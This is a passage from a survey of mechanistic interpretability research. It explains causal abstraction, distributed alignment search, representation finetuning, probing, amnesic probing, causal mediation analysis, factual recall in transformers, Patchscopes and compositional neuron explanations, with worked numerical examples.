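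One correct output could be luck, so the experimenter repeats the test. There are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. If the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, and also passes the corresponding test for the location that holds $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, this requires that

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

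for every input $x$ and every intervention that the alignment covers. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $I \leftarrow i$ sets the activations $I$ to the values $i$. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It should make no difference whether the experimenter intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm.

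Real networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so the group scores them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the adding network were right on 900,000 of the million pairs, its IIA would be 0.9. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy. Swaps between different inputs can also test the network in internal states that no single input could produce.

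*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the group's approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. The researchers who studied the Mary and John sentences found the important heads first and worked out the algorithm from them. Starting with the algorithm suits people from linguistics and cognitive science because their fields already have candidate algorithms.

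Geiger and colleagues took their first large test case from logic. The network has to decide how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up a tree. BERT, a transformer from Google, reached 88% on the hardest version of the task, compared with 46% for an LSTM. The interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree and the LSTM did not. This fits the idea that BERT succeeded because of its internal structure, but the comparison cannot prove it because the two networks differ in many other ways.

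### Learning where to look

These early experiments had two weaknesses. The researchers had to try possible locations one at a time, and they assumed that each variable of the algorithm had its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this assumption can fail.

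The network computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs. For the base (false, true), the neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94). For the source (true, true), they hold (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron represented $p$, copying its value from the source into the base should make $p$ true and the output "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false".

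The algorithm is nevertheless in the network, at an angle to the neurons. A distributed interchange intervention swaps a direction instead of a neuron:

$$\mathrm{DII}(b, s, R) = b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula replaces the base's component along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the right direction is $R = (0.94, 0.34)$, which gives $Rb = 0$ and $Rs = 1$, the values of $p$ in the two inputs. The result is (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

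In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent, the method that trains the networks themselves:

1. Start with a random rotation of the activations at one place in the network.
2. Pick a base and a source, rotate their activations, swap some of the rotated coordinates and rotate back.
3. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
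4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, and repeat with new pairs. The network's own weights never change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So AABB and ABCD are true, and ABCC is false. For the algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the two results, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons scored 0.60. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

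They also checked whether the variable that DAS had found was the relation itself, since a network might seem to store "the first pair matches" when it only stores both objects and compares them later. They searched the learned directions for the identity of the first object and again scored about 0.5, so the network had computed the relation itself. In a second experiment, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another seemed to store the fact that one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and the IIA was again 1.00. But this representation split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the perfect score had not settled what the network stored.

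DAS can also produce false positives. On random, untrained networks of modest size, its IIA did not exceed chance, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. In a random layer that large, some directions will change the output in the right way by accident. Restricting the alignment to rotations is one protection, since a later proof shows that the test becomes uninformative if the alignment can take any form. Researchers also dispute whether swapping a learned subspace can activate pathways that the model does not normally use.

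### Four algorithms for one question about prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if a given price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. With those limits, the right answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time without further training.

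They improved DAS for this work. In the original version, the experimenter has to decide how many rotated coordinates a variable occupies, and a representation with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 choices. The new version, Boundless DAS, learns that number along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap, then gradually forces the weights towards 0 or 1.

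The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table shows the highest IIA at any of the places they tested and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | What the model would work out on the way | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
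| Mid-point distance | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base input has a price of $1.00 and limits of $2.00 and $6.00, so the answer is "No". In the source input, the price is above the lower limit. Under the left-boundary algorithm, swapping in the source's result makes $1.00 count as above $2.00. Since $1.00 is also below $6.00, the model should now wrongly answer "Yes". Alpaca behaved as predicted on 90% of such swaps at the best location. This is higher than its accuracy on the task itself, which can happen when a swap leaves the model in a better state than its own computation did.

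The first two algorithms are compatible, since left boundary tracks one of the two checks and leaves the other to the final step. The remaining two algorithms score much closer to their baselines than the first two do. The result of the check appears at one token shortly after the price, around layer 10, and the model later copies it to the last token. Each variable takes up only 5 to 10% of the representation.

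Wu and colleagues reused the learned rotation in new settings without retraining it. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The score was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On a set of questions that Alpaca had got wrong, the highest IIA was still 0.71, so the model was apparently using the same procedure even when its answer was wrong.

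These transfers are stronger evidence than the main scores. When the researchers ran the search on an untrained network of the same design, some alignments reached 0.69, about the score from always predicting the most common answer. They even found directions that made this network favour the words "dog" and "give". But every alignment from the untrained network fell to zero on the transfer tests.

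The task is a very small part of what Alpaca can do. The method could only choose among algorithms that somebody had already thought of, and it needed a task with a clear algorithm. Wu and colleagues also point out that a description of the model with perfect IIA would be correct, but perhaps not the only correct one.

### One vocabulary for many methods

Geiger (2023) claimed in a talk to other researchers, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction. The 2025 journal paper argues this in detail. For each method, Geiger and colleagues ask what simple causal model the researcher is implicitly comparing with the network.

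Causal mediation analysis, which Bau's group used to find facts, compares the network with a chain of three variables: the input, one internal component and the output. In the adding network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. If only the stored $x+y$ changes, the output rises from 6 to 12, an indirect effect of 6. If the input changes but $x+y$ stays at 3, the output is 3 + 6 = 9, a direct effect of 3. A component carries the whole effect only if the indirect effect equals the total. Path patching, the finer version used on the Mary and John example, is an interchange intervention whose inserted values come from an earlier interchange intervention.

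Experiments that damage a component with zeros, average values or noise compare the network with a cruder model, whose middle variable records whether the component has been damaged. Many circuit studies are of this kind, because they check that a behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. The variable does not record what the component represents, so these studies can show that a network uses a concept but not how the network uses it.

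Probes and sparse autoencoders translate activations into new variables, which a researcher can then test with swaps. A linear probe gives the directions it reads from, while DAS learns a rotation using an algorithm as a guide. A sparse autoencoder is trained without such a guide, so somebody has to match its features to concepts afterwards. Its translation is also only approximate, because in practice it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, rotations should be enough to find every variable, but researchers have already found "onion" codes in small recurrent networks that need a nonlinear translation.

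The shared vocabulary shows how explaining a model differs from steering it. An interchange intervention inserts only values that some real input produces, while steering can push activations to values that no input would produce. Steering may even act on a component that is identical for every input and so doesn't help the network tell inputs apart. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering can show how to control a network's reasoning without revealing what that reasoning is.

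However, researchers cannot use the framework alone to choose between explanations. They still have to decide which interventions to include, how to measure the similarity of two outcomes, and whether to report the average or the worst case. The paper says these choices depend on the purpose, and suggests that safety may require a perfect match on some inputs. A graded match could therefore mean quite different things in two studies.

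*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops the philosophical side of the theory into a general account of explaining a system by what it computes. Members of the group have also worked on practical comparisons, including AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and Potts has written an essay replying to sceptics of interpretability.

### From analysis to training

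Early on, the group tried the reverse of DAS, which keeps the network fixed and changes the alignment. In interchange intervention training, the researcher fixes the alignment and changes the network's weights until the chosen parts of the network encode the chosen variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applies this training to the sentence task on which BERT had only partly followed the tree, in the hope that teaching BERT the missing relations would let it solve the task completely.

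*ReFT* (2024) goes further and drops the algorithm. Its subject is representation finetuning, a cheap way to adapt a language model to a task. The usual cheap method, LoRA, learns a small update to the weights. ReFT leaves every weight alone and learns to edit the activations at a few tokens and layers while the model runs. The main version, LoReFT, changes one term in the formula for a distributed interchange intervention:

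$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $h$ is the activation under edit. In DAS, the new values along the directions $R$ came from a source input, as $Rs$. Here they come from $Wh + b$, a small linear function that training adjusts until the model gives the desired answers. For a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, an edit along four directions needs 4 × 4,096 numbers for $R$, the same again for $W$, and 4 for $b$, or 32,772 in total.

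The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on more than 20 datasets. LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA. The researchers report that LoReFT had the best results among such methods on commonsense questions, instruction-following and language understanding, but do not claim this for arithmetic. Others have since extended LoReFT, and *HEFT* (2025) describes versions for training across separate computers and for combining several skills.

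ReFT's success is evidence that changing low-dimensional subspaces is an effective way to control a model. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the values found in training need not match those that any real input produces. The original intervention could test an explanation because it used values from real inputs.

The group's software library for these experiments, pyvene, serves a similar purpose to Northeastern's NNsight. Pyvene includes the code for the Alpaca study and a tutorial that repeats the experiment with pairs of objects.

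### Measuring whether the methods work

In his 2023 talk, Geiger also said the field needed benchmarks so that researchers could judge success. A few months later, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 English grammar tasks drawn from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each interpretability method being tested has to find a single direction in the model's activations that encodes this difference. The researchers then replace one sentence's value along that direction with the other's.

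They measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a word before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it. If "is" starts at 0.8 and "are" at 0.1, and the swap reverses them, the result is log 64, or about 4.2. A swap with no effect scores zero.

Because DAS is flexible enough to force arbitrary outputs, Arora and colleagues added a control task in which each method tries to impose a meaningless mapping. A second score, selectivity, adjusts for how well the method does on that task. These are the results for five of the seven methods on the largest model tested, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters:

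| Method for finding the direction | Effect of the swap | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect and is therefore the best method according to the paper's summary. But the linear probe is the most selective method on every model with 160 million parameters or more, and on the three largest models DAS is also less selective than a simple difference of averages. Much of the effect of DAS seems to come from its freedom to impose outputs, so anyone who wants to know what the model itself uses has reason to give selectivity more weight.

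Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow how a one-billion-parameter model learned two difficult pieces of grammar. These were the rule that words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negative one, and the link between a question word and the gap it leaves later in the sentence. Tests of the model's answers alone could not have shown when the mechanisms behind them formed. Both mechanisms appeared in distinct stages early in training and moved information through several positions.

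*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can separate facts about the same thing. Swapping the part of a model's representation of Paris that holds its country, for example, should change the country but no other facts about the city. ROME was tested in a similar way, but on neighbouring facts about other subjects. The benchmark compares five families of methods on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. A version of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best.

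Both benchmarks rest on the assumption that swaps are the right way to judge a method. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests the measures themselves, using simulated systems instead of language models.

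## Technion and Tel Aviv trace how language models process words and facts

Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Haifa and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University came to interpretability from natural language processing, where researchers already had names for much of what a sentence contains, such as parts of speech, grammatical relations, and the people and places it mentions. Belinkov, Geva and their colleagues therefore tend to ask which parts of a language model carry such information and how it reaches the model's prediction of the next word. They often start with one kind of information and follow it through the layers, whereas the Stanford group usually starts with an algorithm for a whole task. The Israeli groups also distrust scores that haven't been compared with a proper baseline.

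### What a probe can establish

Belinkov began with probes, which he and his colleagues used in 2017 to find out what translation networks learn about morphology, the way words change form. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed what such experiments, including his own, can establish.

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the part of speech of 87.8% of words. If 80% of the words were nouns, always guessing "noun" would do nearly as well. Another useful baseline is a probe's score on a network with random weights.

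The probe might also be learning the answers itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this with a control task, in which they gave words random labels that a probe could learn only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For example, a simple probe might score 90% on the real task and 65% on the control task, giving it a selectivity of 25 points. A more complex probe might score 95% and 88%, making it more accurate on the real task but less selective, at 7 points.

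Even a selective probe may detect a property that the model does not use. Belinkov, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Some prefer linear probes because they have less capacity to learn the task on their own. Others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the model's representations contain. Belinkov thinks the choice depends on the question, and that probes are better suited to comparing how easily a property can be extracted than to judging a model's quality in absolute terms. Researchers have to intervene on the representations to find out whether the model uses the property.

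### Amnesic probing

A group at Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, had already designed such an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well once that information is gone. They removed it as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
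2. Delete the directions that the classifier reads from.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Deleting anything from a network may harm it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the final layer, to check that losing the property could account for the damage.

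The table shows BERT's results on words that were visible in the input. The figures in brackets are the scores from always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
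| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can easily find where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers but not in the last one. Deleting part-of-speech information from the last layer lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than five.

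The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them at random lowers accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, the targeted and random deletions both left accuracy at 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

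### Direct and indirect effects

Amnesic probing removes a property from a whole layer, so it can't show which heads or neurons carry it. To find these heads and neurons, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used a method that statisticians can use to separate a drug's direct effect on a disease from its indirect effect through a mediator, such as the aspirin that patients take for a side effect. Vig and colleagues, who included Belinkov and a statistician from Tel Aviv, treated the input sentence as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

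They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

Now take a group of neurons as the mediator. The ratios in the next two steps are invented for illustration.

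- **Indirect effect:** Keep "nurse" in the sentence, but give the neurons the values they would have for "man". If the ratio rises to 0.70, the indirect effect is 0.70/0.14 − 1 = 4.
- **Direct effect:** Change "nurse" to "man", but hold the neurons at their values for "nurse". If the ratio is 12.6, the direct effect is 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89.

In this example, nearly all the effect bypasses the chosen neurons. The two parts add up to 93, close to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the parts approximately summed to the total in their experiments, though this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network. Activation patching is the step that measures the indirect effect.

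Vig and colleagues studied attention with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the model has to work out who "she" is. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The effects of single neurons were strongest in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and in the first hidden layer. On sentences like the one about the nurse's remark, the average total effect was 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

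### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but researchers had paid more attention to the attention heads. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. An MLP layer multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, this is

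$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second is its value. If an input scores 2 on the first key, −1 on the second and 0.5 on the third, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, the output is $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$. Each hidden neuron is therefore one memory. In ROME, by contrast, the whole second matrix is the memory, and each key is a pattern across all the hidden neurons.

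Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in NLP then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes. But the strongest examples don't show everything a key responds to, and only one student judged each key.

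To interpret the values, the researchers projected them onto the vocabulary. They multiplied each value vector by the matrix $E$ that the model uses at the end to score possible next words:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(v_i E)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i$. If a key detects a pattern and its value predicts what comes next, the most likely word in $p_i$ should match the word that followed the key's strongest example. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In one match, the text "But when bees and wasps resemble each" activates a key whose value gives the highest probability to "each", the last word of the example.

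A typical input activates hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-ranked word was not the highest-ranked word of any single memory. Labels for individual memories therefore leave much of the layer's output unexplained. Researchers still interpret MLP layers as collections of memories, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

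### How a model recalls a fact

The memory account describes what an MLP layer could store, but not how the model retrieves a particular fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied retrieval in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Geva was then at Google DeepMind, and one of her co-authors was at Tel Aviv University. The team studied two models, GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and for each used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

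Only attention can move information from one word to another, so they blocked it between chosen words. A head calculates a score $s_{ij}$ for how strongly position $i$ should attend to position $j$, then turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes that share zero and redistributes it among the others. The researchers called this attention knockout and applied it to every head in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could pass through the next. Attention knockout shows when the final word depends on information from an earlier one, whereas causal tracing, the method behind ROME, looks for states that can restore an answer.

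Blocking the final word's access to "Beats Music" in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the relation, "is owned by", in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35 to 45%. The final word's position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

Before that transfer, the model collects information about the subject at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues projected the state at this token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then measured what share of the tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten neighbouring early MLP layers to zero at this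 token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore supply most of these associations.

The model still has to select "Apple" from everything it associates with Beats Music. In GPT-2 XL, the output of attention in at least one layer had the final answer as its top word at the last position for 68.2% of the sentences, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. Attention also did more than copy the most prominent word. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, and attention raised it to first.

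The heads' weights seem to contain some of the facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights directly linked the subject to the answer. This complicates the account behind ROME, in which middle MLP layers store the fact and attention carries it to the end. According to Geva and colleagues, early MLP layers and attention heads store factual associations too.

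Much of this evidence, though not the knockout results, depends on projecting intermediate states onto the vocabulary, which is only approximate, especially in early layers. The pattern may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention matters more than the MLP layers.

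### Patchscopes puts hidden states into words

Projecting a state onto the vocabulary gives a list of words, and a probe gives one of a fixed set of labels. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, wanted fuller descriptions. The team, which included Geva, used a language model to produce them from its own activations:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and store the state at the last token in one layer.
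2. Write a second prompt that gives a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the state at "x" with the stored one.
4. Let the model continue writing.

When the state comes from the first two layers of Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, the text describes a country in the United Kingdom, which fits "Wales". At layer 4 it describes a title held by queens, and at layer 6 it describes Diana. The model appears to combine the words of her name gradually, starting with the last word and working backwards.

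In steps 3 and 4, the model can also add facts that the stored state never contained. For example, if the state only identifies the United States, later layers can still supply New York as its largest city. The researchers say the method shows what the model can decode from a state, which may be more than the state holds. However, the new prompt prevents the model from drawing more information from the original text.

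Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact and common knowledge. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of them and worse on one. On naming a company's chief executive, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the test conditions favoured Patchscopes. Its answer counted as right if the correct word appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any choice of target layer, while the probe had to rank the right answer first. The probes also had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples for half of the tasks, though needing none is one of Patchscopes' real advantages.

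The researchers also used it to correct mistakes. A model may correctly answer who created Visual Basic and who runs Microsoft but fail to name "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 50% when the researchers moved the state representing the company to the position where it was needed to answer the second question. Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.7%. The demonstration covered only 46 questions, and the researchers already knew where each one divided into two. They also counted a success if moving the state between any pair of layers worked.

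### Internal signs of error

Belinkov's group returned to probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model's activations reveal that its answer is wrong. The researchers had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark from the activations.

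Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that decide whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They used another language model to find these exact answer tokens. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the answer or of the question. The table gives results for Mistral-7b-instruct. Each score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

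| Method | Trivia questions | Pronouns and gender bias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gain was smaller in some cases, such as trivia questions with Llama 3, where changing the token raised the probe's score only from 0.81 to 0.83. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer.

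A probe trained on one dataset transferred only to tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several representations of truth, rather than the single general one that earlier research had suggested. They could also use probes to predict what kind of error a model tends to make, such as repeating the same wrong answer or giving many different ones. In some cases, the probes identified the right answer to a question that the model consistently got wrong.

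Probes alone can't support the title's claim that models "know" more than they show. An error detector can be useful in practice even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, but this detector's failure to transfer between tasks is a serious limitation.

### Circuits that change with position

The group has also worked on finding circuits automatically. The researchers who studied the Mary and John sentence worked out by hand which heads matter at which word. Automatic methods often ignore position and give each connection between components one score for the whole sentence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, working with Bau and Aaron Mueller, showed how this can go wrong in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). If a connection scores +5 at one word and −5 at another, the total is zero and the method discards it. A connection that scores 1 at each of ten words gets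 10 and looks more important than one that scores 8 at a single crucial word.

They measured both problems on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Preventing positive and negative scores from cancelling changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while using different subsets of the data with the same method changed only 3.9%.

Their solution extends edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a connection without rerunning the model for each one. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

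$$g \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is what $u$ sends in the original run, $z_u^{*}$ is what it sends with a changed prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is how sensitive the final score $M$ is to the input of $v$. The original formula works only if both components are at the same word. Haklay and colleagues added the connections by which an attention head reads from earlier words. They replace a single query, key or value vector, calculate how the head's output changes, and use that change in the formula.

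Position is hard to compare across sentences of different lengths. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war", but another sentence might have the two words "Black Plague" in the same role. The researchers therefore divide each sentence into labelled spans, which they call a schema, and add up the scores within each span. A language model can write the schema and apply it. The resulting circuits were about as faithful to the full model as those from schemas people designed.

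On a task where GPT-2 small has to give a later year than the one in the prompt, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every word. But across three tasks and two models, the new method also gave a better balance between size and faithfulness.

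Members of Belinkov's group have also helped build MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding and related methods, and have studied how models do arithmetic and how to choose SAE features for steering.

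## MIT studies the structure that models learn

Jacob Andreas and Max Tegmark lead separate interpretability programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Andreas works on language, and he and his students study what a model represents about the situation a text describes and how to describe a network's units automatically. Tegmark has a background in physics, and his group looks for simple geometry in a model's activations and for laws that govern how models learn.

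### Describing a unit with a logical formula

Bau's Network Dissection labels each unit of an image classifier with only the concept that best overlaps its activations, which can be misleading. For example, it labels unit 106 in the classifier ResNet-18 a bullring detector, but Mu and Andreas (2020) found in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* that the unit responds to most kinds of sports ground.

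They let an explanation combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try, so they used beam search. They started with the labels that overlapped best, extended each with every other label, kept the ten best results and repeated.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 40 showing bullrings and 40 showing tennis courts, and the images contain 50 pixels of each. The label "bullring" scores 40/110, or 0.36, on intersection over union, while "bullring OR tennis court" scores 80/120, or 0.67. For unit 106, the measured score rose from 0.05 with one label to 0.17 with ten, and the average over all units rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this gain is automatic, because a search over longer formulas includes the shorter ones. An average overlap of 0.099 also leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

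The formulas helped Mu and Andreas distinguish units that detect abstract concepts from polysemantic ones. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A person still has to interpret the formulas. For example, the unit with the seemingly random formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

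Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Many of its units responded to crude cues, such as "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was +0.31. A unit that is easy to describe may therefore be a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. They also used the formulas to change both models' predictions in expected ways, by inserting words or pasting in pieces of images.

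The method's formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations into ranges and explained each range. The method's beam search can also miss the best formula by discarding a partial formula that would have led to it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search that always finds the best formula.

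### Keeping track of beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models represent changes that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and somebody takes the key, the chest is now empty. They took the idea from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to the set of situations that could be true.

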